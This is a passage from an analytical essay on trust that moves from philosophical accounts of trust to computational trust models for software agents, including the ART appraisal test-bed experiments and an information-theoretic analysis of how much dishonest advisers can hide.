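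The account's weak point was its appeal to goodwill. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor to be professional without expecting any goodwill. In a 1994 paper, Richard Holton pointed out the opposite problem, that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. He proposed that trusting someone means relying on them from what he called the participant stance, ready to feel betrayed if they fail. People take this stance when they treat someone as a person who can wrong them or earn their gratitude, rather than as a mechanism to predict.

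Holton's best example is a shopkeeper who discovers that a new assistant has a conviction for petty theft. The shopkeeper can decide to trust him with the till, perhaps to help him reform, without believing that he will be honest. This would be hard to explain if trust were a belief, because people can't simply decide what to believe. In another of Holton's cases, members of a drama group let themselves fall into each other's arms. Nguyen replies that people do this exercise because they don't yet trust each other. Similarly, the shopkeeper may only be acting as if she trusted the assistant.

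Coleman's rule can still easily explain her decision. With the buyer's stakes of 10 and 40, the threshold for handing over the till is again 80%, but it drops to 50% if she also values his reform at 30. She may also expect the gesture itself to make him more honest, in which case the relevant probability is that he will be honest if she trusts him.

Zac Cogley doubts that the participant stance solves the problem it was meant for, since a trickster can take it towards a victim. Cogley thinks that to feel betrayed is to feel that someone has violated an important relationship, so the clearest cases of trust are between friends, partners, and parents and children. Others think betrayal is too dramatic a test of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that philosophers who credit the test to Baier overlook half of her claim, that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down".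 The Hedgehog Review (2001) objects to Baier's remark that she trusts a plumber to do a non-subversive job. It argues that she knows she can complain and warn her neighbours, so she has confidence in the sanctions and no need to trust the plumber. All these people could hire the same plumber on the same terms, so they disagree about what the word "trust" means.

A readiness to feel betrayed may be part of trust, or the feeling may just follow when trust fails. The second view fits with treating trust as an estimate. A buyer orders because it thinks Ash will probably deliver. If Ash breaks its promise, a human buyer resents it, but less so if a flood prevented delivery. People also resent burglars, whom they never trusted, so wrongdoing seems to be what warrants resentment, with or without trust.

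A readiness to resent can deter cheating, because a supplier has more to lose by cheating a customer who is known to hold grudges. But it then works as an incentive, and a purchasing program could create the same incentive by announcing that it never returns to a supplier that cheats it. Baier's distinction is therefore useful even to a buyer that has no feelings, because the policy only makes sense if the program can tell cheating from bad luck. It should drop Hazel for keeping a deposit, but it shouldn't drop Larch because of a flood.

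### Optimism and commitment

In a 1996 paper, Karen Jones described trust as a feeling of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that they will respond to the thought that someone is counting on them. Feelings can lag behind evidence, and so can trust. Nguyen describes beginning climbers who know that modern ropes don't break in normal use but can't stop worrying about theirs. One trainer has them jump off the wall repeatedly until the worry goes away. Giving these climbers a more accurate estimate of the risk wouldn't help, because they already know that the rope is very unlikely to break.

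In Jones's account, optimism also affects how people interpret what they see. If a friend is late, someone who distrusts her may take it as a sign that she doesn't care, while someone who trusts her will probably blame the traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones's warning that trusting "opens one up to harm, for it gives rise to selective interpretation".

Some of this charity is good inference. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the friend is considerate, and an inconsiderate friend is five times as likely to be late. One late arrival lowers the odds only to about 20 to 1, so traffic remains the better explanation. But after four late arrivals, if they are independent, the odds are about 6 to 1 that she is inconsiderate. Someone who blamed the traffic each time and then forgot about it would still put the odds at 99 to 1 that she is considerate. The mistake is to explain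 the evidence away because of a good opinion of the friend, and then treat that opinion as if it had been tested. Jones is probably right that people do this, and it matters for predicting how long they will put up with a bad partner. A designer has no reason to build this mistake into a purchasing program. Someone who worries that an accusation would damage the friendship can keep accurate odds and say nothing.

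The philosopher Katherine Hawley approached trust through distrust, which she argued is more than the absence of reliance. The University of St Andrews, where she taught, illustrates this with the example that hardly anyone relies on their friends to buy them champagne five days a week, but it would be strange, or even cruel, to say that they distrust their friends. According to Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. If they have no commitment, neither attitude is appropriate.

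This account doesn't require goodwill or any other particular motive. Hawley also uses it to argue against Hardin, as *Trusting What Ought to Happen* recounts. An honourable opponent doesn't count your interests among their own, and you may know that without distrusting them. Cohen's suggestion that a banker can trust a shipowner by relying on his word closely resembles Hawley's account.

A model that uses only the probability of performance doesn't capture this distinction. On Sun and colleagues' scale, a node that certainly won't forward packets gets the lowest trust value, whether or not it ever agreed to forward them. This doesn't matter for choosing a route, but it matters a great deal when a buyer generalizes from one good to another. If Ash promised bolts and didn't send them, the buyer should expect less of Ash's promise to send nuts, but if Ash never offered to sell bread, the fact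 that it sent none is no evidence about nuts. Sierra and Debenham handle this correctly because they forecast what a supplier will do given what it has signed.

Hawley's account also connects competence with honesty, a relation she examined in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (2015). In a later book, she argued that a trustworthy person avoids leaving commitments unfulfilled, which an agent can do by working harder or by promising less. Fir, which fails at a quarter of its orders through lack of skill, could become trustworthy without becoming more skilled if it could recognize and decline the orders that are beyond it. A buyer should therefore record which orders a supplier turns down, but most of the counting models don't account for these refusals.

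### Trusting as not checking

The philosopher Arnon Keren argued in 2014 that someone who trusts treats their trust as a reason not to take precautions. This is a reason not to act on evidence that the trustee might fail, rather than one to weigh against that evidence. For example, a parent who hides a camera in the nursery doesn't fully trust the babysitter, however honest the parent believes the babysitter to be.

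Nguyen has a similar idea but extends it to things. He defines trusting X to do something as having "an attitude of not questioning" that X will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept without thought that X will do it, and also to deflect questions about that acceptance. Evidence that would weaken an ordinary belief may therefore not be enough to reopen the question. Nguyen explained in the New Statesman (2021) that he and his wife share an online shopping list, and that he buys whatever is on it, often without remembering which of them entered an item. The list works as an extension of his memory, which he calls both efficient and dangerous.

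Many philosophers deny that anyone can trust a chair or the weather, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. Nguyen replies that earthquake survivors say the ground betrayed them, and that climbers say they trust their ropes. Sanford Goldberg has suggested that people who feel betrayed by a device are really blaming its makers. But a climber with an old rope cares about what has happened to it since it left the factory, not about the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen argues that people make such things part of how they act, so a broken rope feels like a failing hand. He accepts that trust in other people's goodwill or commitments is another kind of trust.

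His strongest evidence that trust isn't an estimate comes from a car accident in which a driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he would have given the same assessment of the average driver as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much. But he couldn't stop worrying about them, and he describes this as a loss of trust.

A buyer has to decide how much to check as well as what to believe. Suppose an inspection costs 3 and catches every bad consignment in time to prevent a loss of 40. It is worth its cost if

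(1 − p) × 40 > 3,

which means whenever p, the chance of a good delivery, is below 92.5%. The buyer should inspect consignments from Ash, which are acceptable 90% of the time, but not those from a supplier that succeeds 95% of the time. So a program that only maximizes expected profit will leave some suppliers unchecked without having any special attitude towards them.

Even the resistance to new evidence that Nguyen describes can be rational. Suppose a rumour lowers the better supplier's figure from 95% to 92%, so that inspecting becomes better than not inspecting by 0.2 per order. If reconsidering the arrangement costs 1 in staff time, the buyer should ignore the rumour for a single order but reconsider for ten. Working this out each time would take the thinking the buyer hoped to avoid, so it needs a rule fixed in advance, such as reopening the question only after two bad deliveries in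 a row. Nguyen gives much the same justification, that limited minds have to settle some questions in order to think about others.

Keren's claim is harder to accommodate, because a precaution would be out of place for his truster even if it were free. A decision-maker who cares only about the outcome should normally accept a free camera, since they can ignore any footage they don't need. The exception is when the camera changes what the babysitter does. She may find it and take offence, or behave well only in front of it. Experiments on monitoring have looked for such effects, and the parent should weigh them against what the camera would reveal. Even if a free camera had no such effects, Keren's truster and the probability-maximizer would act differently, so their disagreement isn't only about the meaning of "trust". The probability-maximizer's choice seems to protect the child better,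 though some parents may value a relationship in which they don't check on the babysitter.

A buyer that stops checking also loses the evidence that would show when to start again. If Elm, the supplier that may be waiting for a large order, learns that the buyer has stopped opening its boxes, it can gain by cheating on small orders too. One solution is to inspect a few boxes at random. Nguyen's definition seems to allow something similar. He imagines a researcher named Esi, who studies how unreliable memory is but acts without hesitation on her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. In his view she trusts her memory, because she questions it in general but not on particular occasions. A buyer that reviews a supplier's figures once a year and otherwise accepts what arrives would also count as trusting.

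### Whether complete knowledge leaves room for trust

The sociologist Georg Simmel wrote in 1908 that someone who knows everything doesn't need to trust, and that someone who knows nothing can't rationally trust. Baier made a similar point, which *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, applies to religion: if only beings with limited knowledge can trust, an omniscient God can't trust anyone. Durante, in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, likewise argues that if information were certain, it would exclude the risk that trusting involves.

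This contradicts Sierra and Debenham's entropy formula, which gives a partner the highest trust value when the outcome is certain. Castelfranchi and Falcone avoid the conflict by keeping the degree of trust strictly between 0 and 1, because they hold that trust is never certainty.

"Complete knowledge" may mean knowing a partner's habits or foreseeing each of its actions. A buyer that knows Ash's exact habits still doesn't know whether the next delivery will be the one in ten that falls short. It still risks a bad delivery, and an order is worth 5 on average. A buyer that could foresee every delivery would order only when the parts were going to be good, which would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 per occasion. Only this second buyer has no need to trust. An agent that knows its partner's character perfectly can still need trust if the partner's conduct varies.

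The argument also doesn't show that trust and certainty are opposites. A bet requires some chance of losing, but a gambler can be almost certain of winning. Trust could likewise require some uncertainty and still grow as the uncertainty shrinks. Whether to call it trust when no uncertainty is left is a matter of taste, and the choice would not change any order.

To be certain of an outcome, an agent may have to give up some of what it wants. Durante describes a producer who wants a band to perform. She can sign a contract that compensates her if the band doesn't appear, have the musicians mime to a recording in case they are in no condition to play, or rely on them to play well. Miming removes nearly all the risk, but also the live performance, which may be what she wanted to show the audience. Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly warn that an agent that trusts too little and specifies every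 detail of a task can't benefit from what the trustee knows. A buyer that rejected every departure from the specification would lose Birch's better deliveries along with its worse ones.

### Whether software can trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, although it may trust something that has neither. Many programs store explicit lists of beliefs, goals and intentions, so they meet this condition if a stored sentence counts as a belief. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, where they define trust as one agent's belief about how trustworthy another is towards it. In their example, a person drives a car on a program's instructions, and the program takes over when it detects danger. To decide when to take over, the program has to predict whether the driver will follow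 an instruction. That depends partly on whether the driver trusts the program, so the program needs beliefs about the driver's beliefs.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues divide the driver's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and calculate the program's trust as a weighted sum of its beliefs about the three. Baier's goodwill therefore becomes one more variable to estimate. A weighted sum isn't the best way to combine them, because with equal weights, a driver who is entirely benevolent and honest but can't drive at all would score 0.67. Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply their factors, so a driver with no ability would score 0.

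Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, analyses trust in digital settings, which she calls "e-trust", starting with agents that have no mental states or feelings. Each agent divides another's successes at a kind of task by its attempts and compares the result with a threshold set above the average for all the agents. Agents can still deal with a newcomer that has no record, but Taddeo doesn't call this trust. She compares them to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who deal with each other before they trust each other. Like the simple proportion that Sun and colleagues rejected, this ratio would rank a newcomer with one success in one attempt above Ash.

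The more original part of her account concerns what trust does. She argues that trust is not a separate relation between a buyer and a seller. It is a property of their dealings, which makes a purchase take less effort because the buyer neither does the work itself nor supervises the seller. She measures its level with the formula

y = (1 − 2x)³,

where x is the share of its resources that the truster spends, from 0 to 1. An agent that spends nothing has a trust level of 1, one that spends half has 0, and one that spends everything has −1. At a quarter, the level is 0.125. Taddeo allows other odd powers for other settings, and higher ones pull the values in between closer to 0.

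The formula measures supervision, which can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the trustee. In the inspection example, the buyer leaves a supplier unchecked if it succeeds 95% of the time and a failure costs 40. If a failure would cost 100, an inspection costs 3 and saves 5 on average, so the buyer should inspect. Trust would then fall under Taddeo's formula, though the buyer's opinion of the supplier is the same. The formula would also imply that a buyer that can't afford any inspectors trusts everyone completely. Keren might accept the first result, since he also connects trust with the absence of precautions. The second is hard to accept on any account of trust, because a buyer without inspectors may be very worried about its suppliers.

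Taddeo also extends her definition to people, defining trust as the property of being advantageous to a truster who considers the trustee trustworthy. One of her examples is a gullible customer who picks a bank at random and lets it pay his bills because he doesn't want to think about them. If the bank robs him, the arrangement has not been advantageous, so by her definition he seems never to have trusted the bank. Most people would say he trusted it and shouldn't have.

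Critics doubt that e-trust is trust. Taddeo cites Helen Nissenbaum's argument that digital settings lack the physical contact and the social and moral pressure that trust depends on. Durante describes a related view that people can rely on artificial agents but not trust them, because trust requires a human relationship and people want predictability from a machine. He himself thinks that trust may apply, since the interactions of autonomous agents always have some unpredictable outcomes.

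Whether a purchasing program can trust depends on the account of trust. It can estimate ability and motive, and record commitments. It can also fit Nguyen's description, at least functionally, if it can inspect a delivery but has a rule that normally stops it from doing so. A program with no feelings can't resent anything, so it can't trust in Holton's sense. But if Cedar takes the money and sends scrap, the program's owner has lost the money and can complain, so nobody has to settle whether Cedar betrayed the program.

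## How the information-based model performed in a simulated market

In 2008, Harbers and colleagues, including Sierra and Debenham, tested whether the information-based model leads an agent to good suppliers. They built an agent around the model, ran it in a simulated market against cheats and dupes, and concluded that information theory is appropriate for modelling trust. The agent did learn whom to avoid, but information theory probably contributed little to that.

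### A market in opinions about paintings

The market was the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) test-bed, a simulator that researchers built to compare trust models under the same conditions. Its players are programs, called appraisers, that value paintings for clients at a fixed fee. Each painting comes from an artistic era, and each appraiser values paintings from some eras more accurately than others, though its competitors can't see which. When an appraiser gets a painting from one of its weaker eras, it can buy an opinion of the painting's value from a competitor. The competitor may put no effort into the opinion, or may take the money and send nothing. Appraisers can also buy one competitor's report about another, called a reputation, which may be false.

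The simulator combines the opinions into a weighted average, using weights the appraiser supplies. It does this itself so that appraisers can't pick the opinions they like after receiving them. It then reveals the true value, and the most accurate appraisers gain clients.

Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, give the arithmetic for a competition held on the test-bed in 2006. The typical error of an honest opinion, as a share of the painting's value, was

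s + 0.5/C.

Here s ranges from 0.1 for an expert to 1 for an appraiser that knows little about the era, and C is the money spent studying the painting. An expert is typically off by 60% if it spends 1 and by 15% if it spends 10. A buyer therefore has to judge both what a competitor knows and how much it will spend studying a painting for someone else's client.

### From the model to a working agent

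For every competitor and every era, the agent keeps a probability distribution over ten grades of opinion. When it learns a painting's true value, it grades each opinion it bought:

grade = 10 × (1 − |opinion − true value| / true value).

An opinion that is 20% too high or too low gets an 8. The lowest grade is 1, which the agent also gives when a competitor promises an opinion and never sends it. To grade a competitor by reputation, the agent averages the reports from agents it trusts and multiplies the average by ten.

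The agent then reduces the whole record to one grade, a weighted average in which each entry has a weight of 1/(age + 1). A grade from the previous round counts half as much as a new one, and a grade from nine rounds ago counts a tenth as much. Grades that come from reputation count 0.3 times as much as grades from experience. If a competitor earns a 9 this round and other agents' reports put it at 5, the average is (9 + 0.3 × 5)/1.3, which rounds to 8. (The printed formula divides by the number of grades instead of their total weight. This is presumably a slip, because it would give a competitor with ten flawless rounds a 3.)

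The average becomes a constraint of the form "at least this grade, with this certainty", and the agent finds the maximum entropy distribution that satisfies it. For example, if an opinion has a 60% chance of being grade 7 or better, grades 7 to 10 get 15% each and the six lower grades get 6.7% each.

This is much simpler than the 2005 model. The agent calculates each distribution from scratch, so it uses neither minimum relative entropy updating nor the decay equation. It also averages the record before calculating any entropy, so it loses information about a competitor's consistency, which Sierra and Debenham wanted trust to measure. Unless the certainty varies, two competitors with the same average get the same trust value, even if one always sends middling opinions and the other alternates between excellent and worthless ones.

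Constraints of this form also can't express that a competitor is bad. A cheat earns only 1s, so the agent's constraint is that the cheat's opinions will be of grade 1 or better, which is true of every opinion. Maximum entropy then makes all ten grades equally likely, as it would for a stranger.

### Distance from an ideal appraiser

To get a trust value, the agent compares this distribution with an ideal one, in which the top grade is very likely and all the others are very unlikely:

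trust = 1 − Σ P_actual · log(P_actual / P_ideal).

Swapping the two distributions in the 2005 formula removes the infinite penalty for a partner that never does something acceptable, as long as the ideal distribution gives every grade some probability. But trust still has no fixed lower bound, because a bad partner's score depends on how small the designer makes the smallest probabilities in the ideal distribution.

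Harbers and colleagues don't give numbers for their ideal distribution. Suppose it gives the top grade a probability of 91% and every other grade 1%. With base-2 logarithms, five kinds of appraiser would score as follows.

| Opinions the appraiser sends | Trust |
|---|---|
| Grade 10 in 91% of cases, each other grade in 1% | 1 |
| Always grade 10 | 0.86 |
| All ten grades equally often | −1.67 |
| Always grade 9 | −5.64 |
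| Always grade 1 | −5.64 |

An appraiser that is always off by 10% scores the same as one that never sends anything, and both score far below one whose opinions vary widely. This happens because relative entropy compares the two distributions grade by grade, without accounting for how close 9 is to 10. The "at least" constraints reduce the penalty, since an appraiser with an average of 9 is assumed to also send some 10s. If the certainty is 91%, this appraiser's trust value rises to −1.07. That is still much too low for the agent to deal with it, so the designers presumably used a less strict ideal.

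The agent buys opinions and reputations from every competitor it trusts at 0.5 or more, and it answers requests only from those competitors. Under the ideal in the table, an agent that started from ignorance would trust everyone at −1.67 and never buy anything. Harbers and colleagues avoided this by having the agent start each game with a trust of 1 in everybody, a value they chose rather than derived from information theory. The agent therefore starts by fully trusting competitors it knows nothing about, but if a competitor's cheating later brings it back to a uniform distribution, that competitor gets a very low score.

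The agent also spends heavily on every opinion it agrees to provide and reports its trust values truthfully. When the simulator requests weights, the agent uses its trust in each appraiser, including itself, for the era in question.

### The games

Harbers and colleagues wrote four simple opponents. Cheat promises everything but sends nothing, and it values its own clients' paintings without help. Naive always trusts everyone, works hard on every request and reports a perfect reputation for every agent. Changing behaves like Naive for ten rounds and like Cheat afterwards. Providing resembles the version of the agent that uses experience and forgetting, except that it gives reputations to anyone who asks.

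They then ran versions of the agent that used different kinds of information. An equal split would have given each player about 20 clients in every game. The last two columns are for Cheat, or for Changing in the games where Changing replaced Cheat.

| Opponents | Information used | Agent's clients | Agent's money | Cheating opponent's clients | Cheating opponent's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
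| Cheat, Naive | Experience | 26.4 | 40,700 | 24.5 | 45,957 |
| Cheat, Naive | Experience, forgetting | 25.0 | 40,262 | 25.9 | 47,975 |
| Cheat, Naive | Experience, forgetting, reputation | 26.7 | 41,461 | 24.7 | 46,097 |
| Changing | Experience | 6.6 | 25,817 | 33.4 | 44,189 |
| Changing | Experience, forgetting | 18.8 | 33,864 | 21.2 | 36,211 |
| Cheat, Naive, Providing | Experience, forgetting | 22.7 | 34,245 | 23.1 | 43,252 |
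| Cheat, Naive, Providing | Reputation, forgetting | 21.1 | 28,713 | 22.3 | 45,337 |
| Cheat, Naive, Providing | Experience, forgetting, reputation | 24.5 | 35,099 | 21.3 | 41,076 |

In the game that Harbers and colleagues plot, the information-based agent competed against Cheat and Naive. Its valuations were poor in the first round, while it still trusted Cheat, but then became the most accurate in the game. It could draw on Naive's expertise as well as its own, whereas Cheat had only its own. Naive kept paying for opinions it never received and ended up with fewer than nine clients.

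The agent also finished with the most money in the plotted game, but this wasn't typical. On average, Cheat finished richer than the agent in all eight match-ups. Cheat collected fees for opinions that cost it nothing to produce, and Naive never stopped paying them, while the agent spent its own money on good opinions for others. This generosity, rather than poor estimates, may explain why the agent finished with less. Harbers and colleagues judged performance mainly by the number of clients, because more accurate agents attract more clients. That is a fair way to judge what the agent had learned, but the 2006 competition went to the richest player, and by that rule the agent would, on average, have lost to Cheat in every match-up.

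The only significant difference among the three versions in this market was that the one with all the information got 26.7 clients and the one without reputation got 25.0. This difference is probably due to chance or to some side effect of the agent's strategy, because the only player supplying reputations was Naive, which described everyone as perfect. Harbers and colleagues accept that those reports can't have helped.

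The games against Changing gave the clearest result. Forgetting raised the agent's share from 6.6 clients to 18.8 because it let Changing's average fall sooner when its results worsened. Suppose Changing earns a 10 in each of the first ten rounds and a 1 in every later round. With forgetting, its average falls to 7.0 after one bad round and 4.8 after three. Without forgetting, the average is still 7.9 after three bad rounds and takes 14 bad rounds to reach 4.8. Forgetting limited the damage but didn't prevent it, since Changing still finished with more clients and more money. Any method that favours recent results, such as a beta model with a forgetting factor, would have a similar advantage.

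In the market with Providing, all the differences in the number of clients were significant. Adding reputation to experience and forgetting gained the agent 1.8 clients, and adding experience to reputation and forgetting gained it 3.4. The version that used only reputation and forgetting still did far better than Naive, which had 12.7 clients in those games. It might have done better if it had given some informants more weight than others. If Providing reports 0 for Cheat and Naive reports 1, the agent's simple average gives Cheat a middling score, even though Naive gives everybody a 1.

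### What the games can't distinguish

Harbers and colleagues had good grounds for saying that experience, forgetting and reputation each helped their agent in at least one market. But they also wanted to show that the information-based approach suits modelling trust, and for that they needed to compare it with a different trust model. They compared the agent with versions of itself, with Providing, which used the same trust model, and with opponents that learned nothing from experience. No agent used the beta model or a plain average of past grades.

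The opponents were also too easy to tell apart. Each either sent every opinion it promised or, once it started cheating, sent none. A program that permanently dropped anyone who failed to deliver once would have caught Cheat in the first round and Changing as soon as it started cheating. Such a crude rule would do badly in a market where honest suppliers sometimes fail to deliver by accident, but in these games honest opponents always delivered.

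Harbers and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. They say that more complex opponents and larger markets would be more informative, that the test-bed did not let them use the parts of the model that deal with preferences and power, and that ART has so many variables that results are sometimes hard to explain. Because the model only maintains trust values, they also had to invent a strategy for the agent, which they say may have influenced the results.

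The weights are one place where it could have done so. Teacy and colleagues explain that for unbiased and independent opinions, the best weight is inversely proportional to the square of the typical error. Suppose one appraiser is typically off by 20% and another by 60%. The best weights are nine to one, and the combined opinion is off by about 19%. With weights of two to one, it is off by 24%, which is worse than the 20% from using the better appraiser alone. The agent buys only from competitors with trust values between 0.5 and 1, so if it uses the same values as weights, no competitor can get more than twice the weight of another, however much better its opinions are.

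Teacy and colleagues' agent, IAM, won the 2006 competition against a field of 17 entries, beating its nearest rival in the final by about 28%. For each competitor, it kept a table of 100 combinations of expertise and spending, and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every opinion. It allowed for the chance that a competitor would change its spending, one in ten per round in their example. It then weighted each competitor's opinions according to the errors it expected. A separate test classed a competitor as a liar if even the worst honest appraiser could not plausibly have made the errors observed. This test is lenient, since a competitor that overvalued five paintings by the same proportion would fail it at the 1% level only if it put them at more than 3.6 times their true value. A competitor that valued every painting at zero would pass, although the table would still lead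 IAM to give it little weight.

IAM's victory is better evidence for a Bayesian trust model than the 2008 games are for an information-based one, because the competition included other people's agents. But IAM had two advantages that had little to do with trust models in general. Its designers knew the formula the simulator used to generate errors, and buyers in a real market have nothing like that. It also had a careful spending strategy. *Decision making matters* (Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues, 2013) notes that, according to ART's creators, the most successful competitors concentrated less on trust than on how to invest their earnings.

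Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang raise further objections to ART and to TREET, a later test-bed that simulates a marketplace. Both rely mainly on simulation and so don't reflect real conditions, and neither was designed specifically to test whether a reputation system can withstand unfair ratings. Such test-beds also often offer only one measure of performance.

### Separating the trust model from the decision

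Jelenc and colleagues suspected that the results of trust model comparisons depended partly on the decision rule the experimenter had attached to the models. To check, they tested five models on the same task under two rules. One rule always picks the most trusted partner, and the other picks at random, with each partner's chance proportional to its trust value. Their simulated market had 100 agents with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and higher-quality agents were more likely to report honestly on others. They averaged the results over 30 runs of 500 rounds each.

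The table gives two scores for each rule. Accuracy measures how well the model ranks all the agents, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Utility is the quality of the chosen partners as a share of the best available. Three of the models need cut-offs for what counts as good service, and their figures use the middle setting.

| Trust model | Accuracy, most trusted | Utility, most trusted | Accuracy, proportional | Utility, proportional |
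|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Beta reputation system | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Travos | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrust | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

EigenTrust, a model for file-sharing networks, has the lowest utility when the agent picks the most trusted partner and the highest when the agent picks in proportion to trust. It assigns zero trust to partners whose service is usually below the cut-off, so under the proportional rule the agent almost never chooses them. The beta system ranks partners very well under the proportional rule, but its trust values cluster around one half, so the agent chooses good partners only slightly more often than bad ones. Its utility is 0.56, compared with about 0.5 for picking at random.

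The cut-off also affects utility. When Jelenc and colleagues raised it from 0.50 to 0.75 for Travos, which also uses the beta distribution, Travos's utility under the most-trusted rule rose from 0.78 to 0.96, just above that of Yu, Singh and Sycara's model.

None of the five models measures trust by entropy, but the experiment is relevant to models that do. Sun and colleagues' entropy scale ranks suppliers in the same order as their probabilities, so a buyer that always picks the most trusted supplier will make the same choices with either measure. But suppose a buyer chooses between two suppliers, which perform 90% and 60% of the time, with chances proportional to its trust in each. It will pick the better supplier 60% of the time if it uses the probabilities, and 95% of the time if it uses the entropy values, 0.53 and 0.03. Entropy would look like a large improvement, even though the buyer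 using probabilities has the same information and could do as well by changing how it chooses.

Jelenc and colleagues recommend testing trust models without any decision rule, by giving every model the same experiences and checking how well it ranks the agents, because models that choose different partners learn from different evidence. This is the right test for a model meant only to estimate trustworthiness. It is less helpful to a buyer, who needs to find a few good suppliers and doesn't care how the bad ones compare. With the higher cut-off, Travos had an accuracy of only 0.54 under the most-trusted rule, but most buyers would be very happy with its choices. Jelenc and colleagues also tested only one kind of market, in which nobody's quality or honesty ever changed, so we can't infer much from their rankings about which model would best handle a partner like Changing.

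The information-based model still lacks an easy test of whether its relative-entropy formula helps. Someone could keep the 2008 agent's strategy and opponents, replace the formula with the average grade or a beta estimate, and choose the best threshold for each version. If the client shares stayed the same, the entropy calculation would have contributed nothing in that market. A fairer test of Sierra and Debenham's idea would also include suppliers with equal average grades but different consistency, and an agent that keeps the full distribution of grades.

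## What can be learned from advisers who may lie

In Harbers and colleagues' games, the agent averaged the reports of all the informants it trusted, so Naive's praise for everybody counted as much as an accurate report. A buyer can do better if it knows how often each adviser tells the truth, and better still if it also knows what the adviser does the rest of the time.

### Trust along a chain

A node in a wireless network often has to rely on another node it has never used, so Sun and colleagues proposed axioms for recommendations. Trust should not grow as it passes along a chain, so a buyer should not trust a supplier more than it trusts the adviser that recommends the supplier, or more than the adviser trusts the supplier. An extra recommendation that agrees with the others should not reduce trust. Several recommendations that come through one source should not count for more than the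 same number from independent sources.

Suppose the adviser's recommendations are correct with probability p, and the adviser puts the chance that the supplier will perform at q. The buyer should then put it at

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If both figures are 0.9, the result is 0.82. Engineers use the same rule for two noisy channels in a row, where a message arrives intact if neither channel flips it or if both do. A third link of 0.9 lowers the figure to 0.76, and ten links lower it to 0.55, hardly better than a coin toss.

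The second term in effect assumes that a wrong adviser always reports the opposite of the truth. Sun and colleagues chose it so that an adviser who is right half the time leaves the buyer's estimate at 50%. If the adviser answered at random in those cases instead, the two links of 0.9 would give 0.86, and even an adviser who was honest only half the time would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.70.

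To combine independent chains, the buyer multiplies their odds. A chain that gives 0.82 has odds of about 4.6 to 1, so two such chains give about 21 to 1, or 95%. This assumes that the buyer began at even odds and that the chains' errors are unrelated. If each chain has three links of 0.9, two separate chains give 91%, but two chains whose reports both come through the same adviser give 86%. That second figure could never exceed 90%, however many people the adviser quoted, because the adviser may be wrong.

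The version of the scheme that uses entropy trust values directly takes a weighted average of the chains instead, so a second matching report doesn't increase trust, even if it comes from an independent source. This satisfies the axioms, which only require that trust not decrease, but it ignores useful evidence.

The buyer also has to learn p. In the wireless scheme, a node compares each recommendation with what it later observes, and counts the recommendation as good if the two are close enough. Honest advisers can fail this test. In one simulation with 20 nodes, three malicious nodes mistreated only half of the others, and the two halves came to distrust each other's recommendations even though everyone except the malicious nodes was reporting honestly. Their distrust was partly justified, because a node in one half was a poor guide to how the malicious nodes would treat the other half.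 So p measures how useful an adviser's experience is to this buyer, as well as the adviser's honesty.

### How much a liar can hide

Sun and colleagues have nodes ignore any adviser that is wrong more often than right, because a malicious node could choose its lies to do the most damage. *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) calculates how much information such an adviser can destroy.

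In their model, an adviser has dealt with a supplier n times and tells the buyer how many of the deliveries succeeded. The buyer knows n and, before hearing the report, considers every number of successes from 0 to n equally likely. The buyer also knows the probability p that the adviser is honest, and p can stand for the share of honest advisers in a crowd. An honest adviser reports the true number, while a dishonest one reports whatever will give the buyer the least information. The report's usefulness is the mutual information between the report and what the adviser saw.

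Take an adviser with five dealings, three of which succeeded. It will report "three" with a probability of at least p, since an honest adviser always would. For this report to tell the buyer nothing, the adviser must be just as likely to make it after seeing any other number. So the probability of hearing "three" must be at least p whatever the adviser saw, and the same argument applies to each of the six possible reports. Their probabilities add up to 1, so 6p can't exceed 1. Reports can therefore be worthless only if p is at most 1/6, or in general

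p ≤ 1/(n + 1).

Whenever p is that low, liars can make the reports worthless. They have to choose their answers so that each of the six reports, counting those from honest advisers, comes up one time in six whatever the adviser saw. If p is exactly 1/6, a liar can do this by picking one of the five false numbers at random.

If p is lower still, a skilled liar must sometimes tell the truth. Suppose only 10% of advisers are honest and the rest always lie. The true number then comes up 10% of the time and each false number 18% of the time, so a buyer that hears "three" can infer three is the least likely answer. To prevent this inference, a liar has to report the true number about 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game that uses an ace, a king and a queen. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies and says "the queen", Alice knows he has the ace.

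When more than 1/(n + 1) of advisers are honest, the buyer always learns something, and the liars' best strategy is to pick a false number at random. The table gives the worst case for five dealings. Its last column shows the buyer's estimate, using Laplace's rule, of the probability that the next delivery will succeed after an adviser reports that all five did.

| Share of honest advisers | Information in a report (bits) | Chance that "five out of five" is true | Chance the next delivery succeeds |
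|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.585 | 100% | 86% |
| 75% | 1.19 | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 50% | 64% |
| 25% | 0.03 | 25% | 54% |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 50% |

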